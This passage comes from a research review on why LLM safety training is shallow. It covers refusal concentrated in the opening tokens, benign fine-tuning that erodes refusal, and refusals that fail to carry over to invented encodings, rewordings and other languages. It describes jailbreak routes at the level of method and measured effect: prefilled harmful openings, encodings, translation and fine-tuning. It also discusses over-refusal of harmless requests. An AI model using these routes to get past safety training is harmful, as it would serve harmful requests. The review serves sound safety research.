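KL(P_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ P_base(· | x, y_<k)).

Here y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the two P's are the models' probabilities for the next token. In the Llama 2 and Gemma models they tested, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

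The opening words of an answer matter so much because a model that starts by refusing tends to keep refusing, even without safety training. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with a standard refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A developer can therefore make a model look almost safe by teaching it little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

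Conversely, when an answer already contained the beginning of a harmful response, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Testing with ordinary harmful requests wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the model would open nearly every answer with a refusal. The Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

These results fit the wrapper view, since the change is small and the model can still produce the harmful continuation, but they don't rule out the character view. A refusal phrase is strong evidence about who is speaking, so a few words might be enough to select a speaker who refuses. A harmful opening would be evidence for a speaker who complies, which is similar to how Marks and colleagues explain jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance. But if the Assistant's character is this easy to override,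 this form of safety training hasn't fixed it very firmly.

### Why training favours the opening words

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern by the size of the training signal at each position. In imitation training, the loss on a word with probability p is −ln p. Before the model turns its scores into probabilities, the word has a score z, and the loss changes with that score at the rate

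∂(−ln p)/∂z = −(1 − p).

The signal on a word is therefore proportional to 1 − p, so training on a word that already has a high probability changes the model very little. For example, a base model might give the opening word of a refusal a probability of 1%, but give the later words probabilities close to 100% once the refusal has begun. The last row of the table uses a probability closer to those that Lyu and colleagues measured.

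| Word in the training answer | Probability p | Signal 1 − p | Loss −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word of a refusal | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| Later word, idealised | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Later word, closer to measurements | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

In the idealised case, the opening word gets about 50 times as much training signal as a later one. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for imitation training and DPO. If the base model is almost certain of every later word, and training takes a limited number of small enough steps, the probabilities at later positions stay close to the base model's. This holds for DPO, even though DPO also trains on harmful answers, because Lyu and colleagues assume the base model continues those answers confidently too.

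The effect must be weaker in practice than in the idealised case, because in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B the probability of the next word rose sharply after the opening but levelled off closer to 0.5 than to 1. At 0.5, a later word still gets half the signal of the opening word. A refusal can also contain hundreds of later words, so even signals of 0.02 each could add up to more than the opening word's signal if they all changed the weights in the same direction.

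But the signal on later words doesn't teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In ordinary safety data, every later word of a refusal follows an earlier part of the same refusal, so the model only learns to continue refusing. Qi and colleagues had already pointed out that people rarely write examples in which someone begins to help with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because it scores answers the model writes itself. A model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice recovering from one.

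Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, propose a more general cause. They argue that in all next-token training, the training signal weakens with position because later words influence less of the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a KL divergence from the base model of about 1.8 at the start of an answer and 0.5 later on. If weakening with position were the whole explanation, changing the training examples should make little difference.

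### Training that reaches further into the answer

Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. This made it diverge more from the base model later in its answers, and often made it more resistant to attack.

Lyu and colleagues tested the role of the data more directly by further training Llama 2 7B Chat on three kinds of refusal: ordinary refusals, refusals that followed a harmful opening, and refusals that followed a harmful passage inserted partway through a refusal. For the inserted passages, they tried 32 positions and trained on the one from which the model was most likely to continue harmfully. They then measured how often the model continued harmfully after 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text.

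| Training examples | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Refusals after an inserted passage | 7–21% | 3–6% |

All three models learned by imitating refusals, so the differences between them come from the situations in the training examples. Shallowness therefore results from training data in which every answer refuses from the first word, together with an objective that does little to change anything else, and not from fine-tuning itself. The table also shows that practice with harmful openings helped when harmful text appeared in the middle of an answer, but much less than practice with that situation did.

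Other methods change the training objective. Bach and colleagues first lowered the probability of tokens that the base model preferred more than the safety-trained model did, while the model was writing. The divergence from the base model stayed between 6 and 10 throughout the answer, and the rate of harmful continuations in one test fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. They then built a similar penalty into training, which reduced successful attacks by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models. The penalised tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so part of the divergence reflects style, and a larger divergence doesn't by itself show that a model is safer.

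Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions became active together on harmful inputs, both at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer. This cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama and Qwen, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The result supports their diagnosis that these models often had a usable internal signal of harm that didn't lead to refusal. They didn't train the connection beyond the first 32 tokens, so the result doesn't show that it holds hundreds of tokens into an answer.

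A safety decision can also be effective when it is concentrated in one place. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning on conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually. The change from training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Training had moved the critical point for safety from the start of the reply to the decision before it.

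Training that rewarded Llama 3.1 8B only for making the correct decision raised its average share of safe answers on five sets of such conversations from 59.9% to 90.4%. With the same instructions but no training, the share was 66.3%. The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, with refusals rising from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another.

In models that reason in writing before they answer, refusal depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, so a study of the refusal direction alone would miss part of the mechanism. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that changing the activations affected refusal less when the written reasoning stayed fixed than when the model could write it again. Reasoning that had already turned towards compliance still influenced the answer after the researchers stopped changing the activations.

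## Whether ordinary further training undoes safety training

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished assistant again to give it a house style or teach it a specialised task. This can make the model more likely to help with harmful requests, even when the new examples have nothing to do with safety.

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) brought this problem to wide attention. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of harmless instructions and answers. Before and after one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers. After training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Mixing 250 to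 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo only to between 19.7% and 22.1%. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models had forgotten their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against harmlessness, but tested neither idea.

The finding has held up in newer models, although the effect depends heavily on the data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers the 105 versions made by training seven of the models with LoRA, three times on each dataset.

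| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal |
|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 21 of 21 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 18 of 21 |
| Coding instructions | 15 of 21 |
| School mathematics | 3 of 21 |
| Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

All three mathematics runs that weakened refusal used the same model, OLMo-2-13B. Runs that differed only in random seed usually ended within a few points of each other, but in one case they were 26 points apart. A developer therefore can't assume a model still refuses just because the training data was harmless or one run was successful.

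### Elasticity: the smaller dataset gives way first

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the loss to the size of the datasets. It treats training as compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Learning to predict text is therefore the same as learning to compress it. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the data that makes up most of the total.

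Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining dataset and a small safety dataset, and a little new data then arrives. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the fit to both older datasets gets worse, and that the change in each is inversely proportional to its size. They write this as

F ∝ |D_i| · ΔD_KL(P_model ‖ P_i),

where |D_i| is the size of dataset i, ΔD_KL is the change in the model's KL divergence from that dataset, and F is the same for every dataset. Two springs joined end to end behave in the same way, since one force stretches the weak spring further than the stiff one. Olmo 3 had about 130 tokens of pretraining for each token of post-training. By this formula, its divergence from the post-training data would grow about 130 times as much as its divergence from the pretraining data.

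The theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. In practice, the model trains on the new data last and no longer sees the old data. Another weakness, which Ji and colleagues name, is their assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset.

They looked for two effects in real models. One, "resistance", means that a model is easier to train back towards its starting point than away from it. To test for it, they saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning a base model, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training backwards gave the lower prediction error in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721, for example). The error may also have been lower because the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

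"Rebound" means that a model with more safety training loses it faster. Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Versions trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost that safety faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second round of training taught unsafe behaviour, so these experiments don't show that a model rebounds when the new data is harmless.

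Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless Dolly examples. They chose the examples either at random or for having a moderate gradient, meaning that training on each example changes the weights by a moderate amount. The share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 7B fulfilled rose from 2.1% to 12.7% with the random examples, but only to 5.8% with the moderate ones. The random examples also left both models' output closer to that of their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. Part of this shift may be stylistic, because the examples with the largest gradients mostly gave very short answers to tasks that chat models normally answer at length.

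The size of the safety dataset can't be the whole explanation. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, gave base models safety training on four datasets that differed in variety, and then trained them on Alpaca. Starting from the same level of safety, the models that had learned from narrower data lost it faster. Their theory includes a rebound force that, in its simplest form, is

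R = −π₊ Σ aᵢ² + π₋ Σ bᵢ².

Here π₊ and π₋ are the probabilities that the model's full answer is safe or unsafe, respectively, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities that token i comes next in safe and unsafe answers. If 90% of answers are safe and every safe answer opens with the same token, the first term is −0.9 at that position. If the safe answers are instead split equally among ten opening tokens, the term is −0.09.

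Huang and colleagues also found that safety training leaves a trace after its effect on behaviour has gone. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the safety score was back near its original level, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had more safety training the first time relearned faster the second time. If the models had returned to their pretrained state, the earlier training would not have made them relearn faster. These results are consistent with the theory but don't test it directly, because the forces it describes are too complex to measure in a large model.

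### Geometry: a path that bends towards the sensitive weights

The second explanation starts from a puzzle. A model with n weights can change in n independent directions. If safety depends on only d of them, training on an unrelated task should almost never disturb it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, make this precise for a random update g of length 1. If P picks out the part of the update that lies in the d sensitive directions, then

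(1 − ε) d/n ≤ ‖Pg‖² ≤ (1 + ε) d/n

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−cε²d), where ε is any small margin and c is a constant. The middle value follows from symmetry. The squares of the update's n coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and d of them average d/n. In a model with 8 billion weights and 8,000 sensitive directions, d/n is one millionth. The part of the update that touches safety is the square root of that, or about 0.1% of its length.

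Real updates aren't random, and Springer and colleagues argue that training can bend towards the sensitive directions even if it starts out at right angles to them. They give three conditions for this:

- A small set of directions has a strong effect on safety.
- The new task's first updates almost entirely avoid those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss turns later updates towards them.

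A made-up example with two weights shows how the third condition works. Let s be the sensitive weight, u the other weight, and L = −u − us the loss on the new task. Both weights start at zero, where only a change in u reduces the loss, so training at first changes only u. Once u has grown, increasing s also reduces the loss. After a short training time t, u is about t and s is about t²/2.

For a small update Δθ, the loss of safety is about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where the matrix F measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the model's safe answers. This loss grows with the square of s, and s grows with the square of the training time t, so the loss grows with the fourth power of t. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, so safety might look stable for a while and then seem to collapse.

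This law holds only for an initial stretch of training whose length the theory doesn't specify. It would poorly describe a whole run in Cao and colleagues' experiments. In the runs that weakened refusal, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training, when a fourth-power curve would have reached about 0.02% of its final height. The comparison is inexact because harmful compliance is a count of answers and the law describes probabilities, but the loss of refusal in these runs clearly didn't start slowly.

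Springer and colleagues confirmed the first condition in models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. They then measured how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this overlap mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that didn't, but with LoRA it had no clear relation to harm. They never measured the curvature in the third condition, because doing so takes too much computation. The experiments therefore show that harmful updates often overlap with sensitive directions, but not that curvature causes the overlap.

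Their paper calls the loss of safety inevitable when the three conditions hold, but its results vary widely. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, training all the weights on 100 school mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.42 and the Llama model's from 1.11 to 1.38. When trained with LoRA instead, the Llama model scored 1.10, no worse than before.

Researchers also dispute whether safety has its own separate set of directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions in which weights move during safety training, harmful training and training on mathematics. The harmful and mathematical updates overlapped strongly, which suggests that models use the same general directions for learning many things. This doesn't directly contradict Springer and colleagues, who define their directions by how sensitive safety is to them, not by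 where training moved the weights. But shared directions would be a simpler explanation than curvature for why unrelated training disturbs safety.

### Routing: a broken link between recognition and refusal

The third explanation is that the model still detects harmful requests, but detecting them no longer triggers a refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, call this a failure of routing. After extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled none of the harmful requests in their test. It fulfilled 59.6% after they trained all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples, and 11.0% after they used LoRA with the same number of examples. Ten safety examples were enough to bring models trained on 100 ordinary examples back to zero.

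To see what had changed, they decoded each layer's activations as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal words' scores still rose through the later layers, but the compliant words' scores rose earlier and ended higher. So the tendency to refuse had survived, but a stronger tendency to comply outweighed it.

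Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the end of the network. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model computes the next word directly from those activations. Copying them would transfer almost any difference in the next word, wherever in the network it arose.

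The recovery results do not necessarily show that the model's safety knowledge was intact. Guo and colleagues infer that it was because making the model begin with a refusal phrase cut its harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, but this also works on base models. Ten examples might likewise teach refusal to a model that had never learned it, so the speed of recovery needs to be compared with how quickly such a model learns, as in the reverse fine-tuning of the counting models.

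Cao and colleagues provide a better test. They trained linear probes on each original chat model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token before the answer. They then applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. For each position, they divided the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests by the spread of the scores, and compared the result with the original model's.

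At the end of the request, all 138 versions kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including one that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests. This is strong evidence that the models had not lost the ability to recognise harm. Just before the answer, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the separation, compared with 87% for the others. The more harmful compliance had risen, the less separation remained at that point (a rank correlation of −0.87).

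Fine-tuning disturbs this last position in any case, because the model computes the first word of its answer there. Cao and colleagues checked for this with a probe for request length. That probe also lost accuracy there, but its losses followed the loss of refusal much less closely. They also found that the harm signal had weakened by halfway through the network in five of the eight models, which is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' emphasis on the final layer.

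The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes could partly be detecting differences in subject. The probes still worked on requests from sources outside their training data, though less well.

### How much of the loss is real

Some reported losses of safety may be measurement errors. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models on tasks with checkable answers and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts from several benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, marked as harmful. For each task, it uses the LoRA version that performed best.

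| Model | Before | Mathematics | Science reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The worst figures come from the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions. These models had learned to reply with a single letter, and often did so even when asked for help with a crime. Llama Guard marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. Most of the other changes are small, and some models became safer.

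The choice of benchmark can also reverse the conclusion. After mathematics training, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another. In many runs, harmfulness rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, so the result also depends on when the researchers stop training.

This objection is strongest when further training has damaged the model's general abilities. Guo and colleagues' safety-trained Llama fell from 63% to 47% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and to 28% after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25%. Researchers need to check an automatic judge's verdicts by hand when the answers come from a model this damaged.

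This doesn't account for Cao and colleagues' results. Their judges labelled incoherent answers separately, and two judge models from different families agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of the LoRA cases. The two studies' results also conflict less than they seem to, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues mostly used narrow tasks, which rarely weakened refusal in Cao and colleagues' experiments either.

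### Tests that could separate the explanations

All three explanations could be partly right. The weights might follow a curved path that disturbs the link between recognition and refusal, and the model's answers might then become more like its base model's. But each explanation leads to a prediction that the others don't.

Only elasticity predicts that the ratio of pretraining data to safety data matters in itself. To test this, researchers could vary the amount of pretraining, give every model the same safety data, bring them all to the same refusal rate and then fine-tune them on harmless instructions. A more striking test would start with a base model whose pretraining text was full of refusals and train it to comply. If elasticity is right, ordinary further training should make the model start refusing again. If refusals and character traits were learned from equal amounts of data but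 one lasted longer than the other, that would count against elasticity, at least as a complete explanation.

The geometric account predicts the timing of the damage. Researchers could test this in a model small enough for them to calculate the curvature, using tasks whose first updates avoid the sensitive directions equally well but whose curvature towards those directions differs. Tasks with stronger curvature should damage safety sooner, after a slow start. Blocking the sensitive directions only at the beginning should delay the damage, while updating the block throughout training should prevent it.

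The most useful experiment on routing would restore the original activations just before the answer, in the middle layers instead of the last one. If the model then refused again and kept refusing throughout its answer, the broken link would lie at or before that point. Cao and colleagues' probes should also be run on the matching base models. If they detect harm equally well there, the signal that survives fine-tuning probably came from pretraining, and its survival shows little about how much of the safety training remains.

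## Whether refusals carry over to unfamiliar wording, languages and topics

People who can only send text to a model can't train away its refusals, but they can make requests in a form that its safety training didn't cover. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called the resulting failure mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model learns to follow requests in forms where it hasn't been taught to refuse. In their clearest example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, refused a request in plain English but answered it when it was written in a standard text encoding that both could read.

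Wei and colleagues concluded from this that the gap between a model's abilities and its safety training widens with scale unless the training keeps up. A model can't comply with a request in an encoding it can't read, so each new form that a larger model learns to read is another in which it needs to refuse. They also warned against assuming that safety training extends far from its data just because it seems to work across languages.

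Their evidence came from attacks, and attackers keep the attempts that work, so it shows that gaps exist but not how common they are. Later researchers therefore varied the form of requests systematically and measured the effect.

### Invented forms of writing

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, wanted a form of text that no training set could contain. They invented simple, reversible rules for replacing characters. Let T be such a rule, U a model's score on ordinary tasks and A its rate of harmful answers. If skills and safety both followed the meaning of a request x, then

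U(x) ≈ U(T(x)) and A(x) ≈ A(T(x)).

At first, Llama 3 8B could not use the new form. It scored zero on every test and gave no harmful answers. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned it on harmless examples in that form. The table gives averages over three runs, with 100 questions per test.

| Test | Ordinary text | Invented form |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 42.3% | 41.7% |
| Science questions | 69.7% | 72.7% |
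| School mathematics | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| Harmful requests answered | 1.7% | 40.3% |

The model's skills carried over almost completely, but its refusals did not. However, the training included many examples of complying in the new form and none of refusing, and harmless training of this kind can weaken refusals in ordinary text too. The 40.3% may therefore result both from refusals not carrying over and from the new examples teaching the model to comply.

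A second experiment avoids this problem because it changed no weights. Li and colleagues put pairs of ordinary and transformed text in the prompts of two commercial models. Harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 12.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini's scores on the three ordinary tests differed by at most 7.3 points between the two forms. Gemini also sided with the user against the reference answer more often (68.7%, up from 52.0%), so the effect isn't limited to refusals.

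If mismatched generalisation is the right explanation, harmful answers should disappear once the model can no longer read the request. They almost did when Li and colleagues deleted characters at random from the transformed text. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% with 5% of the text disturbed to 0.7% with 40%, while scores on the ordinary tests fell almost to zero. With random insertions at 40%, however, the model still answered 36.0% of the harmful requests, even though it scored below 1% on the ordinary tests. Perhaps a few legible words are enough to reveal what a harmful request is about, but not to solve a mathematics problem.

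### Ordinary rewording

Changes that ordinary users might make have a much smaller average effect. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms: the English original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent the same text to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 20 comparisons with the originals, one showed a statistically significant increase in harmful answers, from 7.6% to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, and five showed a significant decrease. In many of the comparisons few answers changed, so they could have missed moderate effects.

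The averages don't show how the answers to individual requests changed. Models gave a harmful answer in at least one other form to between 5% and 13% of the requests they had handled safely in the original form. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.9% of the original requests harmfully, and no other form had a higher rate, but it answered 27.8% of the requests harmfully in at least one of the five forms. Repeating the original prompt five times never changed the verdict for either of the two models that Zhou and colleagues checked, so random variation doesn't explain the difference.

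Someone who tries several wordings is therefore more likely to succeed than the average suggests, but less likely than if the attempts were independent. If each of five wordings had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five always succeeded on the same requests, the chance would stay at 10%. Zhou and colleagues' results fall between these extremes.

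Rewording also made the models refuse 6% to 18% of harmless requests that they had answered before. Those requests came from a different collection, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that rewording makes refusals less predictable without consistently making the models more permissive.

### Other languages

The cleanest tests of transfer between languages use safety data in English only. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reported that, after preference training in English, the chance that the multilingual model mGPT would produce a toxic output fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages.

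Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, also found that training in English reduced toxicity in other languages, but the trained models more often replied in the wrong language and wrote worse text in languages other than English. In one example, the reply to a German prompt was no longer toxic, but it was also no longer in German. A language's share of the pretraining text partly predicted how much its toxicity fell, with smaller reductions in languages that had less text. Both studies measured insults and obscenities in continuations of a text. Refusing a dangerous request is a different behaviour and might carry over differently.

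In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested refusals in eight finished models. They took 200 harmful English requests, removed the words that made each one dangerous, translated the rest into 59 other languages and filled the gaps with suitable terms. They also made a localised version, using groups, events or institutions from the local culture, and put localised requests inside jailbreaks. The table gives the results for six models.

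| Model | English originals answered | Translations answered | Localised requests in jailbreaks answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 31.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 31.8% | 10.2% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% |

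A good safety score in English doesn't guarantee one in other languages, as Olmo shows, and Llama did worst in English. Qwen's rate of unsafe responses stays low across languages, and it refuses few harmless requests, at least on this set. GPT-OSS refuses almost a third of the harmless requests. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the true rates of mistaken refusal are probably lower. Apertus v1.5 looks safe when prompts are only translated, but not when they are also localised and combined with a jailbreak.

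Differences other than language also affect the comparison between English and the other languages. The translations contain new dangerous terms, while the English requests keep their original wording. The English requests are also public, and a developer who trained on them would improve only the English score. Olmo's gap also appeared on a second set of 500 requests, where harmful answers rose from 2.8% in English to 10.7% in translation.

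One remedy is to train the model in the weaker language, but this training needs examples of what to answer as well as what to refuse. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained to imitate human-checked refusals in Hausa also refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding preference training reduced this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test.

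### Other kinds of harm

The evidence on topics is more indirect. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a model that was trained to flag harm related to computer security and instructed to flag nothing else. The model learned to flag harm in general. This is an error in a narrow classifier, but developers want the same broadening when they train refusals on a limited list of topics. However, a model that recognises harm doesn't always refuse, so this result doesn't establish that refusals carry over to new topics.

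*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusals made up about 5% of their fine-tuning data. Such a small set can't contain every harmful request, so the models must have generalised to some extent. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made reasoning models safer across many detailed categories of risk. Both results are consistent with safety training carrying over to topics it didn't cover, but they would also occur if the training data had included examples from every category in the test.

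A model trained to refuse requests about one kind of crime could also refuse requests about another because they share vocabulary, without having any general idea of harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models learn to associate refusal with incidental phrases in harmful training requests, and then refuse harmless requests that contain those phrases. Adding harmless training examples built from the same phrases reduced these refusals. A better test of whether refusals carry over to new topics would use a category of harmful requests that shares little wording with the training data.

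### Imitation and preference training on shifted inputs

The training method might affect how well good behaviour generalises to new inputs. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared imitation with reinforcement learning from human preferences on summarising and following instructions. Reinforcement learning generalised better, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data, but it made the model's answers much less varied. Kirk and colleagues measured the quality of helpful answers, not refusals.

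Newer comparisons disagree about reasoning. Rajani, Gema and colleagues, in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained the same model on the same mathematics problems by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning harmed performance in other areas less, but brought only small gains in mathematics. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that imitation scored higher on all five of its reasoning tests, with 63.3% against 51.2% on a test of graduate-level science. The paper warns against treating this as a general ranking, because the two methods didn't use the same amount of computation or generated text.

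In the same paper, after the model was trained to imitate long written reasoning, its reasoning more often led it to comply with harmful requests. Versions that did this more often were also easier to attack. So a method that extends reasoning to new problems can also make refusals less reliable.

On safety behaviour itself, the results favour preference training over imitation. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that DPO reduced toxicity and that imitating harmless text did not. To separate the method's effect from the data's, they also tried imitation on the preferred answers from the DPO data. The Hausa experiment also favours preference training for reducing mistaken refusals, but there it was added after imitation, so the model received more training as well as a different kind. One plausible reason for these results is that a preference pair shows the model what to avoid, while an example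 to imitate doesn't indicate which features of the answer matter. These results don't establish that preference training makes refusals carry over better to unfamiliar kinds of request.

### Which shifts refusals survive

On average, models still refuse harmful requests that have been paraphrased or translated into a major language, though some requests get through. In less common languages, whether they refuse depends heavily on the model. Models comply much more often when a request is written in an invented encoding that they can read. A model that still refuses after one of these changes can also comply when several are combined. There is good evidence that models recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm, but weaker evidence that they refuse requests involving them.

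How different a request looks to a reader doesn't explain this order, since Chinese looks less like English than some encodings do. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) offers a formal model that may help explain it. Rewording a request shifts the language model's internal representation of it by δ, and Πδ is the part of that shift along directions in which the training examples also varied. Training on those examples can teach the model to ignore Πδ, but not the rest, δ − Πδ. On this account, varied training data can protect against a wording it doesn't contain, as long as the new wording differs from the old in ways that the training examples also varied.

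### Why newer models might fail less

If a new model refuses harmful requests in a form that got past an older one, its training may generalise better, its training data may now include that form, or it may just refuse more requests overall. The two Apertus releases with 8 billion weights illustrate the last possibility. The newer one answered far fewer translated harmful requests but refused more than twice as many harmless ones, so much of the improvement could come from greater caution in every language.

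Written reasoning can also help refusals carry over to disguised requests. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) shows the reasoning model o1 decoding such a request, writing in plain English that its rules forbid an answer, and refusing. Because the model has already decoded the request, a refusal learned on ordinary English can still work. Commercial services may also filter inputs and outputs, which would lower the failure rate without any change in the model.

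An experiment with a known training set could distinguish better generalisation from wider coverage. Researchers would start with a base model whose pretraining data is public and remove the refusals they could find in that data. They would then train several copies on the same number of safety examples, spread over one, five or twenty languages and encodings, and leave the same categories of harm out of every set. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) already used the Tülu 3 models, whose fine-tuning data is public, to study how failures of generalisation arise from that data.

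The tests would use forms and categories that were absent from every copy's safety training. They would include only forms in which the model does ordinary tasks well, so that a failure to understand a request wouldn't be mistaken for safety. Each harmful request would have a harmless counterpart to detect excess caution. If the English-only copy refused almost as reliably as the others, the training would generalise without wide coverage. If each copy refused only in the forms it was trained on, refusals would depend on coverage. The copy trained on twenty forms might also do better than the others on a new form, which would mean that wide coverage had itself produced generalisation.

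For released models whose training data is secret, an easier test is to use an encoding invented after their release. Developers can't have trained the models on it, so any advantage a newer model has must come from something else. Running the test without outside filters, both with and without written reasoning, would show how much of that advantage comes from translating the request first.

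## Whether safety training on conversations carries over to agents

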